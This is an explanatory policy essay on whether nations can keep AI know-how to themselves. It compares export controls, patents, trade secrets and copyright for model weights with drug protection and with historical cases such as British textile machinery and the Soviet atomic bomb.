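# Can national control of AI know-how be maintained? Secrecy, intellectual property and the diffusion of general-purpose technologies

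## What is AI know-how, and what would it mean for a country to control it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To train a model, a developer chooses a design, usually a neural network, and feeds it a large amount of text, images or other data. Specialised chips then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its output is good enough. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that one training run takes far more computing power than one answer, but that most AI computing already went into answers because so many people wanted them.

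AI know-how is everything someone needs to know, written or unwritten, to build and run an AI system, as distinct from the system itself. Governments have tried to keep this know-how within their borders, or at least to withhold the things it depends on. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations and put strict controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. How far such a policy can succeed depends a good deal on which part of the know-how it targets.

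### The layers of know-how

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, the economist Paul Romer (1990) classified goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it interferes with another's. It is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it, which depends on both technology and law. A loaf of bread is rival and excludable, while a design is nonrival and usually only partly excludable.

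Romer gives the example of a hard-disk drive. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If A stands for designs, X for factories and workers, and F for output, then F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), which means that multiplying X by any number λ multiplies output by the same number with no change in A. A trained model resembles the design, and the servers that run it resemble the factories. A country whose design leaks abroad can therefore go on using it as before, but it loses exclusive use.

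Patent, copyright and trade secret law form part of the barrier. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright forbids copying a particular text, program or image but does not protect the idea behind it. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

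Published ideas are the most open layer. Anyone who can read a paper can copy its ideas for free, and nobody can take away that access after publication, although a patent may still restrict what readers sell. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in a 2017 paper. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, its inventors used about as much data and computing power as researchers already had. The advance therefore came from the idea itself, which the paper made available to everyone.

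Code also costs nothing to copy, but its owner has more ways to guard it. Romer mentions encryption, copy protection and laws against copying, and a company can also keep the program on its own machines. These measures don't stop a competent rival from writing a different program that does the same job.

Unpublished training methods include the mix of data, the settings, and the record of promising approaches that failed. An engineer who knows them can pass them on in a conversation, so developers rely on secrecy, backed by trade-secret law, to keep others from using them. Data are also easy to copy. Developers cannot keep others off the public web, but they can withhold records that only they hold. These records matter more as good public text runs short. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) lists further training on proprietary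 data among the ways around that shortage.

Tacit skill, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, is harder to copy than a design. Romer's example is the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and neither person can be in two places at once. An engineer's skill therefore cannot be copied for free, and a country can keep it from others only to the extent that it can retain the engineer or prevent them from teaching.

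A model's weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and a thief with enough computers can run the model without repeating the training. The developer can keep the file secret, as it would code. If it instead publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them later.

Many developers keep the weights private and sell only access to the running model over the internet. The developer can refuse or cut off customers, and they cannot copy the service for free because every answer uses computing time. But a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

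Chips, at the bottom of the stack, are fully rival goods because making another one takes a factory and two users cannot both have all of the same chip at once. Customs officers can also stop a shipment of chips more easily than a file. Exclusion is still incomplete, since a foreign developer may rent remote access to chips from a cloud company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that consumer chips, such as those for gaming, which the American rules left out, could become powerful enough for the uses the rules were meant to prevent.

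A developer needs most of these layers, so a government that withholds one can slow a rival who has all the others. But the layers can partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm gets the same result with fewer chips, and someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without knowing how to train it.

### Invention, first use and adoption

"Diffusion" has two meanings in this subject. Writers on export controls usually mean the spread of know-how from the country that first had it to others. Scholars of national power usually mean the adoption of a technology by firms, public bodies and people within an economy. Either can happen without the other. A country may obtain a foreign model but have few businesses ready to use it, or it may use a technology widely while importing all of it.

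Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, divides technological change into three phases in an interview with The Wire China. They are invention, the first breakthrough; innovation, the first practical application; and adoption, when the technology reaches users such as a small firm in Iowa. Decades can separate the phases. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book, dates the electrical generator to 1871 and the widespread electrification of American industry to decades later.

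The interval may be shorter with AI, but it exists. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes it partly to the time companies need to build products around a new capability, rearrange their workflows and satisfy regulators. Estimates of adoption depend on the measure. Baily and colleagues report that about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, according to a representative Census Bureau survey, whereas McKinsey found 88 per cent in November 2025 among respondents drawn heavily from large corporations. Half of workers told Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, and 13 per cent used it daily. A country can therefore have leading AI developers while many of its small firms do not yet use AI.

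### AI as a general-purpose technology

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for the few inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, that change production across most of the economy. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept in 1995. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses a definition from Bresnahan's later work, which gives such a technology three properties: people use it widely, it keeps improving, and it enables innovation in the sectors that apply it.

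The benefits come late because users have to innovate too. Producers show that the technology works, other industries then invent ways to apply it, and those inventions spur the producers to improve it again. Early on, electricity powered street lighting and street railways. Most of the productivity growth came later, from household appliances and from factories reorganised around electric power.

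Whether AI is a general-purpose technology is partly an empirical question, and one way to test it early is to look at whom employers want to hire. Goldfarb and colleagues compared 21 emerging technologies using 202 million online job postings in the United States from January 2010 to October 2019. For each technology, they measured how evenly the postings were spread across industries, the number and share that were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread. In 2019 machine learning ranked first for the number of research postings and their spread across industries, and about fifth for the spread of all postings. It would not have stood out on the 2010 figures. The method can only rank technologies, because nobody knows the score above which one counts as general-purpose. Machine learning also overlapped so heavily with data science, "big data" and related skills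 that Goldfarb and colleagues regard the whole cluster as the candidate general-purpose technology.

Patents give a more mixed picture. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, studied American patents from 1990 to 2019 and asked how many different fields cite the ones on AI. Their generality index is

1 − Σ sⱼ²,

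where sⱼ is the share of citations that come from technology class j, leaving out citations from a patent's own class. If every citation came from one class the index would be 0; an even split among four classes gives 0.75. AI patents scored between 0.68 and 0.76, depending on which of four methods the researchers used to pick them out. That sounds impressive until one learns that all patents taken together scored higher. This may say more about the index than about AI, since a pool with every kind of invention in it will naturally draw citations from everywhere. Counting patent by patent avoids the problem, and here the average AI patent drew citations from 1.7 to 2.2 broad classes, more than the average patent of any kind.

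Ding treats patent citations and job postings as strong evidence that AI has more general-purpose potential than biotechnology or blockchain. The patent figures from Hötte and colleagues support the comparison with biotechnology less firmly, because patents in biochemistry and genetic engineering also scored high for generality. The job postings favour AI more clearly, although the gene technology they covered was CRISPR, a single editing method that represents only a small part of biotechnology. Results from patents also depend heavily on how one defines AI, since the four methods of identifying AI patents agreed on just 1.36 per cent of them.

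Both studies stop in 2019, before the arrival of ChatGPT and other generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. For these newer systems, Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" of all three properties. In May 2026, 7 per cent of American job postings mentioned AI skills. In the information sector the share was 31 per cent, up from 10 per cent in 2021. Other firms have built coding assistants and robot controllers on top of the models. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reaches a similar conclusion. The evidence for wide use and steady improvement now looks strong. Users have also begun to innovate with the technology, but the large productivity gains that would settle the question tend to come last.

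### Control as delay

A country can rarely keep a technology to itself permanently, and the people who design export controls have long known this. An export control is a legal rule requiring a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. A task force of American executives and officials examined such rules for airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). The report said the rules were meant to protect "lead time" over the communist countries, and called that lead time "extremely perishable".

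The task force reasoned that the leading country must advance without help, while the follower advances both by its own efforts and by what spreads from the leader. It concluded that when both are improving the same technology step by step, the gap narrows with or without controls, and a government can at most slow the narrowing. It considered a conceptual breakthrough easier to protect, because few people have mastered it and they know its worth. It therefore advised refusing exports that would give a rival a breakthrough and being more lenient about small improvements. It added that releasing know-how is irreversible.

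These were the judgements of experienced people in four industries, who did not measure how long any control had lasted. Some of them also fit AI badly. The task force thought that selling a product gave away little, because taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it, and that a patent by itself transfers no know-how. Its main concern was active teaching, through a factory delivered ready to run or a licence with extensive training. Published weights do not fit this pattern, because the recipient can make as many copies of the file as there are computers to run them, whereas the buyer of a jet engine in 1976 could not make a second one. The file still does not teach its recipient how to train the next model.

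The useful question about any measure is then how many months or years it delays a follower, for which layer, and with what drawbacks. The delay is the extra time the follower needs to reach some capability because of the measure, while the lag is the whole time between the leader reaching that capability and the follower reaching it. If a rival would have needed six months without the measure and needs fifteen with it, the lag is fifteen months and the delay is nine. Crediting the whole lag to the measure would overstate its effect by two thirds. Researchers can try to observe the lag, but estimating the delay requires a guess about what would have happened without the measure, so people who agree about the size of a lead can still disagree about whether controls produced it.

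The delay that controls impose also shrinks faster in some layers than in others. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. At that rate, a follower with a fixed stock of chips could, after two years, train a model that would have needed eight times as many chips at the start. The leader gets the same savings and can move further ahead, so a limit on chips may preserve a gap at the frontier without keeping any particular capability out of the follower's reach for long.

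Controls can harm the country that imposes them. In the 1980s a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that security export controls did $9 billion or more of damage a year to American high-technology trade, according to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*. Controls can also harm users. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) object that limiting how AI spreads blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They would put more effort into preparing society for capabilities that will spread regardless. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise wants governments to make the most of "adaptation buffers", the time before a dangerous capability becomes common. Both works are more about misuse than national advantage, but the value of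 a delay to a country also depends on how it uses the time.

### Sole possession or wide use

Two views of national advantage differ on how a country benefits from those months. In the first, the advantage comes from being the only country with the know-how. Wellisz describes the best-known form of this view, leading-sector theory, which holds that the country that moves first in a new industry, such as semiconductors or motor vehicles, gains global economic dominance. Until imitators catch up, it can export what no other country can make and reinvest the profits. On this view, delaying imitators even briefly can justify large sacrifices, because the whole gain comes during the monopoly.

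On the other view, held by Ding, the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that adopts it most thoroughly across its economy, wherever it was invented. He allows that being first may matter most for something like a new drug. If he is right, a control that drives customers or skilled staff away from domestic firms could hurt the country more than delaying its rivals helps it. The value of a lead depends on how long adoption takes. A six-month lead is worth little if domestic businesses need ten years to put the technology to work, unless the leader can use those six months to make its next lead longer.

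## How does protecting a machine-learning method differ from protecting a drug?

Drug makers usually publish a new drug's formula in a patent instead of keeping it secret. Anyone can then read the formula, but for some years the maker can rely on courts and medicines regulators to keep copies off the market.

A drug patent protects the maker's income but does not keep the know-how in one country. A chemist in Shanghai learns as much from an American patent as a chemist in Boston does, and a foreign government that wanted the medicine and did not mind infringing could use the patent to help make it. Anyone who hopes to protect AI the same way should therefore decide whether the aim is to earn money from foreigners or to stop them from having the technology.

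### How the law protects a drug

A company normally files a patent on the molecule before it begins trials in people. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Patents are national, so an inventor must apply in each country and cannot use a patent from one country to sue in another (Calvin and Leung, 2020, *Who owns artificial intelligence?*). Drug companies file wherever they expect large sales.

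Clinical trials often use up about half of a drug patent's 20-year term. Since 1984, American law has let the owner recover up to five of the lost years, as long as the patent then runs no more than 14 years after approval.

Approval gives a drug a separate period of protection that does not depend on any patent. The originator has to prove in clinical trials that the drug is safe and works. A generic manufacturer can skip those trials if it shows that its pill has the same ingredient and acts in the body in the same way, but the regulator does not allow this until the period ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* calls this data exclusivity, because rivals may not rely on the originator's clinical data. A drug with a new active ingredient gets five years, which can fall to four. The FDA also lists seven years for drugs for rare diseases and three for certain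 approvals that needed new clinical studies.

The European Union's new rules are more generous, giving eight years of data protection and one further year free of generic competition, with possible extensions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that the rules enter into force on 23 December 2026.

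Suppose a company files an American patent on a drug in 2010 and wins approval to sell it in 2020. Data exclusivity lasts until 2025 and the patent until 2030, or 2034 at the latest if the company gets an extension for time lost before approval. Rivals can read the formula from about 2012, because patent offices publish applications after 18 months. When the protection ends, the regulator approves generics based on the original trials. A generic manufacturer that challenges the patent early may earn 180 days without competition from other generics.

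Regulators can enforce data exclusivity without searching for copies, because a generic manufacturer must apply for approval and name the drug it is copying. The regulator can then reject the application. In the United States and most other countries, a developer can release an AI model without anyone's approval, so no one has to disclose a copy to a regulator.

### Secrets in drug manufacture

Chemists can confirm the exact structure of a small molecule such as aspirin. Biologics, such as antibodies, come from living cells, and the result depends on the maker's choice of cells, temperatures and purification steps. A patent may describe the antibody without giving rivals the cells or the experience of running the plant. Rivals therefore make close copies, called biosimilars, and must convince regulators that the differences do not matter. A 2010 American law also gives biologics 12 years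 of exclusivity, which the Obama administration proposed to cut to seven, according to *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation*.

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusual test of how much such secrets matter. The American company Moderna makes a vaccine from messenger RNA (mRNA) wrapped in tiny particles of fat. The mRNA carries instructions for building a viral protein. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. The World Health Organization set up a hub in South Africa in 2021 to spread mRNA manufacturing to poorer countries, but Moderna did not share its manufacturing know-how with the hub, so Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, set out to re-create the vaccine from public information. It could use the vaccine's genetic sequence, which researchers at Stanford had read from leftover drops in used vials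 and posted online. By early 2022, after a few months' work, Afrigen had a laboratory version.

Moving from a small-scale copy to factory production took much longer. Afrigen had hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2022 but did not. The team still had to make large batches of consistent purity in a plant that regulators would accept. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from missing know-how, because demand for COVID-19 vaccines was also falling and the hub had limited money. Still, a competent team was able to copy the product on a small scale despite secrecy about the process, but the patent promise alone clearly did not give anyone a working factory. Readers of a published AI method may be in much the same position, able to reproduce it on a small scale but without the experience of large training runs that they would need to use it at full scale.

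### What companies say protects their inventions

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published data on the lawful imitation of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. The figures came from actual imitations for 34 products and from the innovator's estimates for the other 14. On average the imitator spent 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took 70 per cent as long, as Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. But for about one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed.

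The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by about 30 per cent in drugs, 10 per cent in chemicals and 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. The increase was largest for drugs because, without a patent, a rival could often work out a new drug's composition cheaply and start making it. For two unpatented products in the sample, a patent would have made imitation cheaper by forcing the owner to reveal a secret. Mansfield (1984) adds in *R&D and Innovation* that, according to the firms, about half of the patented products would never have appeared without patents. Most of those were drugs, and outside the drug industry the share was below a quarter.

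*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), a later and larger survey, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Product patents averaged 4.3 overall, 6.5 in drugs and 3.4 in computers. Across all industries, lead time averaged 5.4 and sales and service 5.6. Of the 18 industries with the most replies, drugs was the only one in which a majority rated product patents above every alternative. The survey also found that a patent raised imitation costs by 40 percentage points in drugs and by 7 to 15 for major electronics products, which were larger effects than Mansfield had estimated.

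They trace the difference to the nature of molecules. An inventor can show that a molecule is new, and a court can check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to establish whether parts of two complicated machines "do the same work in substantially the same way". Across all industries, the managers' main complaint about patents was that competitors could lawfully invent around them.

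In 1994 Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories. They replaced the seven-point scale with a question about the percentage of innovations that each method had protected effectively. A selection of the averages, from the laboratories of all but the smallest firms, looks like this:

| Industry | Products: patents | Products: secrecy | Products: lead time | Processes: patents | Processes: secrecy |
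|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 54% | 50% | 36% | 68% |
| Computers | 41% | 44% | 61% | 30% | 43% |
| Semiconductors | 27% | 60% | 53% | 23% | 58% |
| All industries | 35% | 51% | 53% | 23% | 51% |

In the drug figures, secrecy scores slightly higher than patents, even for products. This is partly because the survey counted innovations rather than their value, and one patent can cover the molecule that earns most of a company's revenue. Firms also keep a compound secret until they file for a patent. When Cohen and colleagues looked only at firms with sales above half a billion dollars, patents came first for new drugs. For processes, however, drug companies rely heavily on secrecy, which is consistent with the experience with biologics and mRNA.

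Drug and computer companies also patent for different reasons. All 36 drug laboratories that answered a question about motives said they patented products to prevent copying. Among 20 computer laboratories, 90 per cent said they did so to prevent lawsuits, 85 per cent to prevent copying and 80 per cent to have something to bargain with. A computer contains so many separate inventions that each manufacturer needs permission from several others.

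None of these surveys covered software companies, and all predate modern machine learning. Still, a training method is a process, and it usually becomes one part of a complicated product. Levin and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both found patents less effective for processes than for products. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, managers in computers and communications equipment also rated product patents as much less effective than managers in chemicals did.

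### Patents on machine-learning methods

American courts make a machine-learning method harder to patent than a drug. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether a patent claims an abstract idea, such as a formula or a business practice, and if so, whether it adds anything inventive. Running the idea on an ordinary computer does not count as inventive. A training method consists largely of mathematics, so it can easily fail this test.

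In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, ruled that using generic machine learning in a new field does not by itself qualify for a patent. Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show in which cities, but it had not invented a new kind of model. Retraining a model on new data did not make its methods patentable either, because retraining is a normal part of machine learning. The court left room for patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

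The patent office has since tried to make machine-learning methods easier to patent. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way to train a model on successive tasks without losing earlier skills. In September 2025 a panel that included the office's director overturned a ruling that the method was an unpatentable abstract idea. In November the office made the decision binding on its own examiners and judges, though courts do not have to follow it. An American developer can now reasonably hope to patent a better way to train models, but not the use of existing models in accounting or mining.

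A patent is worth little, however, if its owner cannot tell who is infringing. A drug company can buy a rival's tablet and analyse it, but a training method leaves few traces in the finished model, which may sit on servers that outsiders never see. Manufacturers are familiar with this problem. One chemical researcher told Cohen and colleagues that when a process would be difficult to police, "we'll take a second look before patenting."

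Patents also protect a machine-learning method less well across borders. An American patent does not reach training that takes place entirely in another country. American law lets the owner of a patented process act against imports of goods made with it abroad, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit confined that rule to physical goods. The rule would therefore cover a pill from a foreign factory, but probably not an answer delivered over the internet from a model abroad. Meanwhile, unless the government orders secrecy, the patent office publishes the method, so developers everywhere can read it, including those outside the patent's reach.

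Large AI companies file patents anyway, and many of them also give software away. Calvin and Leung attribute the patents mainly to defence. A company with a large portfolio can answer a lawsuit with one of its own, a situation that a Google patent lawyer compared to "mutually assured destruction". Google, Amazon and Facebook held many such patents when they asked the Supreme Court in 2014 to make abstract software patents harder to obtain. Giving software away helped companies recruit researchers who wanted to publish, and it drew customers to their paid cloud services. Apple began publishing machine-learning research in 2017 after its secrecy had made recruitment difficult. Since Calvin and Leung wrote in 2020, several leading laboratories have stopped publishing how they train their best models. Defensive patents do little to protect that secrecy, because each one discloses something.

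### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright covers code that people write, but it is doubtful that it covers a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author, so a work generated entirely by AI does not qualify, as Sprankling explains in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. Training sets the billions of numbers in a weights file automatically, so no person chooses them. A developer could argue that the numbers reflect its staff's choices of data and design, but that argument seems weak because copyright protects an author's expression, not the method that produces a result.

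The doubt over whether copyright covers model weights matters most after a file has leaked. Copyright would bind everyone who copied the file, including a stranger who found it online. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent a takedown notice under American copyright law, but the notice did not lead to a ruling on whether Meta owned any copyright in them. Without copyright, a licence attached to an open-weight model may bind only the people who agreed to it.

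Trade secret law protects training methods, data and unpublished weights without any application or fee. The owner must guard the information and show that it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Protection can last for ever, but it applies only against people who obtain the secret improperly, such as a thief or an employee who breaks a promise. Unlike a patent owner, a trade-secret owner cannot stop a rival who made the same discovery alone. Sprankling notes that a rival who reverse-engineers or independently develops the secret in effect becomes its co-owner.

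Trade-secret law does not protect against independent discovery, which is a serious weakness in a field where many laboratories work on the same problems. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with comparable abilities and described a way to train one. To the extent that DeepSeek developed its method through its own experiments, OpenAI had no claim under trade-secret law. Anything the two methods had in common also stopped being a secret when DeepSeek published.

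AI may weaken trade secrets further. Courts have judged what is "readily ascertainable" by what a person could find out with modest effort. One court protected a list of possible fireworks customers because the owner had spent hundreds of hours telephoning to compile it. Sprankling expects judges to ask in future what an AI system could find out, though courts have yet to adopt that test. Under that test, such a list might lose its protection, and AI agents that can run experiments could put some training methods at risk too.

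### One market or thousands of uses

Even with perfect legal protection, the inventor of a drug and the inventor of a machine-learning method would be in different positions. A drug treats one disease or a few. Its maker knows roughly who needs it, sets a price, and sells a product that patients can use without adapting it. Most of the value of a general-purpose technology comes from uses that its inventor does not own and often has not imagined.

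Suppose a hospital must spend $6 million reorganising its records before a model can save it $10 million. The developer could charge up to $4 million without leaving the hospital worse off. But once the hospital has spent the $6 million, a developer with no competitors could demand $9 million, because the hospital would rather pay that than give up $10 million in savings. A hospital that expects this won't start the reorganisation. The sole owner of a general-purpose technology therefore has a reason to leave users a good part of the value, through low prices, long contracts or free software, because otherwise they won't invest in putting it to use.

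Even inventors of routine products capture only part of the value they create. Mansfield and co-workers studied 17 industrial innovations, mostly of routine importance, and found a median annual return of 25 per cent to the innovating firm and 56 per cent to society. The gap is probably wider for a technology that other firms build their own inventions on. So a country that leads in AI collects fees for access, while the gains from better-run foreign banks and mines stay abroad. A country whose firm owns a drug patent, by contrast, can collect much of what foreigners will pay for the treatment.

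Strong protection may also slow a technology that advances by many small steps. Levin and colleagues cite semiconductors in the 1950s and 1960s, when firms built on one another's work. They think such rapid progress might have been impossible if each firm had held strong rights over its own step. Machine learning has grown in a similar way, so a country that restricted access to its methods would also keep them from its own developers.

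### Where a model resembles a molecule

A finished model is more like a drug than a method is, because it is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Copying a model is even easier than copying a drug, since a generic manufacturer still needs a factory and a regulator's approval. If a rival publishes a stolen weights file, the owner can compare its numbers with the original's, much as a chemist compares molecules.

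A legislature could create a separate intellectual property right for model weights. The United States did this for the layouts of computer chips in 1984, with a ten-year term and an exception that lets rivals study a layout to design a different one. Such a right would suit weights better than patents or copyright do. But it would apply only in countries that adopted it, and a government that wanted a model for its army would have little reason to respect it.

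An AI developer has an advantage over a drug company because it can sell a model's answers while keeping the model private, whereas anyone with a laboratory can analyse a pill once it is sold. Chemical companies once did something similar with new processes. Mansfield asked a group of them how they expected to exploit new technology abroad in its first five years. They planned to use foreign subsidiaries in 72 per cent of cases for entirely new products, but in only 17 per cent for entirely new processes. In the other process cases they planned to export from home, because they feared they could not tell who was copying a process once it had gone abroad.

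Drug patents protect less than people usually assume. If a patented molecule treats a disease by blocking a certain protein, rivals may still block that protein with a different molecule, and they often find one. In Mansfield's sample of 48 products, which included drugs, 60 per cent of the successful patented products had imitators within four years.

Owners can also keep know-how to themselves when patents hardly matter. Levin and colleagues found that managers in a few industries, including guided missiles, rated patents as weak but still thought copying was very expensive, presumably because the products were so complex. The largest training runs may be similar, since they require thousands of chips and a good deal of tacit knowledge. The difficulty of the work would then protect them, and that protection would shrink as the work became easier or as experienced people moved to rival laboratories.

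## How long did countries keep earlier technologies to themselves?

Governments tried to keep industrial know-how at home long before computers existed. Historians can usually measure how long one country took to adopt a technology after another, but part of that lag often came from the follower's poverty, wars or lack of interest rather than from any ban.

### British textile machinery

A 1718 act of Parliament punished anyone who recruited skilled British workers for foreign employers. Artisans abroad who ignored an order to come home could lose their property in Britain. Later statutes banned the export of textile tools and machines, and by 1786 they also covered equipment for working metal and for making paper, glass, pottery and leather (Jeremy, *Damming the Flood*, 1977).

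France kept hiring British workers and buying British machines anyway, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*. One of France's agents was John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who had sided with the exiled Stuart kings. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he spent decades collecting tools and samples for the French government and persuading English workmen to move to France.

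The best-known leak went to the United States. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton-spinning mill in Derbyshire in 1771. In the late 1780s Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, bought spinning machines that local craftsmen had modelled on Arkwright's, but nobody could get them to run properly. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship under Arkwright's former partner, sailed for America in 1789 without drawings. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered mill spinning cotton for Brown's firm.

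The lag was therefore 19 years, and it ended about a year after a trained man arrived. The ban cannot explain all of it, since Americans spent eight of those years at war with Britain and had little capital afterwards. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* attributes the timing around Philadelphia to market forces, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

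Enforcement was poor. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against its discovery. Emigrants could lie about their trade. When a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his tools, American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, and he replied with a line of comic verse about oaths.

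Many British industrialists also disliked the bans, which kept them out of foreign markets and gave foreigners a reason to build their own machines, as Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. By then, much of the skill that individual craftsmen once carried in their heads had been built into machine tools or recorded in blueprints, and British policy was slow to adapt to this change.

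### The atomic bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. During that time the American government guarded its laboratories, tried to buy up the world's uranium and, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, stopped sharing information even with Britain.

Soviet intelligence had infiltrated the Manhattan Project before the first atomic bomb test. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory as part of a British team, gave the Soviets a diagram and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, whom historians had overlooked for 70 years.

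How much time the spies saved is still disputed. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, the American government's history, says only that they "helped speed" the Soviet bomb. A common estimate, repeated in MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, is one to two years. If that is right, without the leaks the American monopoly would have lasted until 1950 or 1951.

The saving may have been smaller. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". Khariton had his colleagues' reputation to defend, but the shortage of uranium also suggests a smaller saving. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945 and had to bring ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and open mines in Central Asia with prison labour, as a review in The New York Review of Books recounts. The bomb could not be tested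 without plutonium, which is made from uranium, so if the uranium supply determined the date of the test, having the design early cannot have brought it forward by much.

The Soviet government also made poor use of some of the intelligence it had. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he presented stolen ideas in seminars as his own suggestions. In the summer of 1945 Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project but still felt no urgency, according to a summary of the historian David Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The bombing of Hiroshima made the matter urgent for them and showed everyone that an atomic bomb could work.

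### Skills that nobody wrote down

One country had a diagram of the bomb but still needed four years to build one. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this was because much of the necessary skill existed only in people. The version of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on the history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the record of other countries' programmes.

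Britain had both the documents and the people when it set out to copy the American atomic bomb in 1947, but the work took five years, longer than the original. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they used a manual that they had written largely from memory. Planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them on the weapon. The explosive charges shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape. The British also redesigned the core twice, so the finished bomb was not an exact copy.

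American designers gave similar accounts. One tried to write a classified textbook on bomb design but gave up because it was "too dynamic." A good physicist needed about five years to become useful, and one designer estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

Skill of this kind can also disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if all countries stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent the bomb rather than learn to build it from documents. On a small scale, the United States lost the ability to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). Few records survived and most of the experienced staff had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

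MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the designers they interviewed had an interest in the answer. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that computer models could not be trusted without testing was a good argument against one. Most had also worked only on compact, highly refined warheads, which leave far less room for error than a crude bomb.

Some of the historical evidence also counts against the theory. Every foreign programme's first test seems to have succeeded. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment" of the 1960s, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in under three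 years, but they were not asked to build it, and the Soviet and British teams had met most of their trouble in building their bombs.

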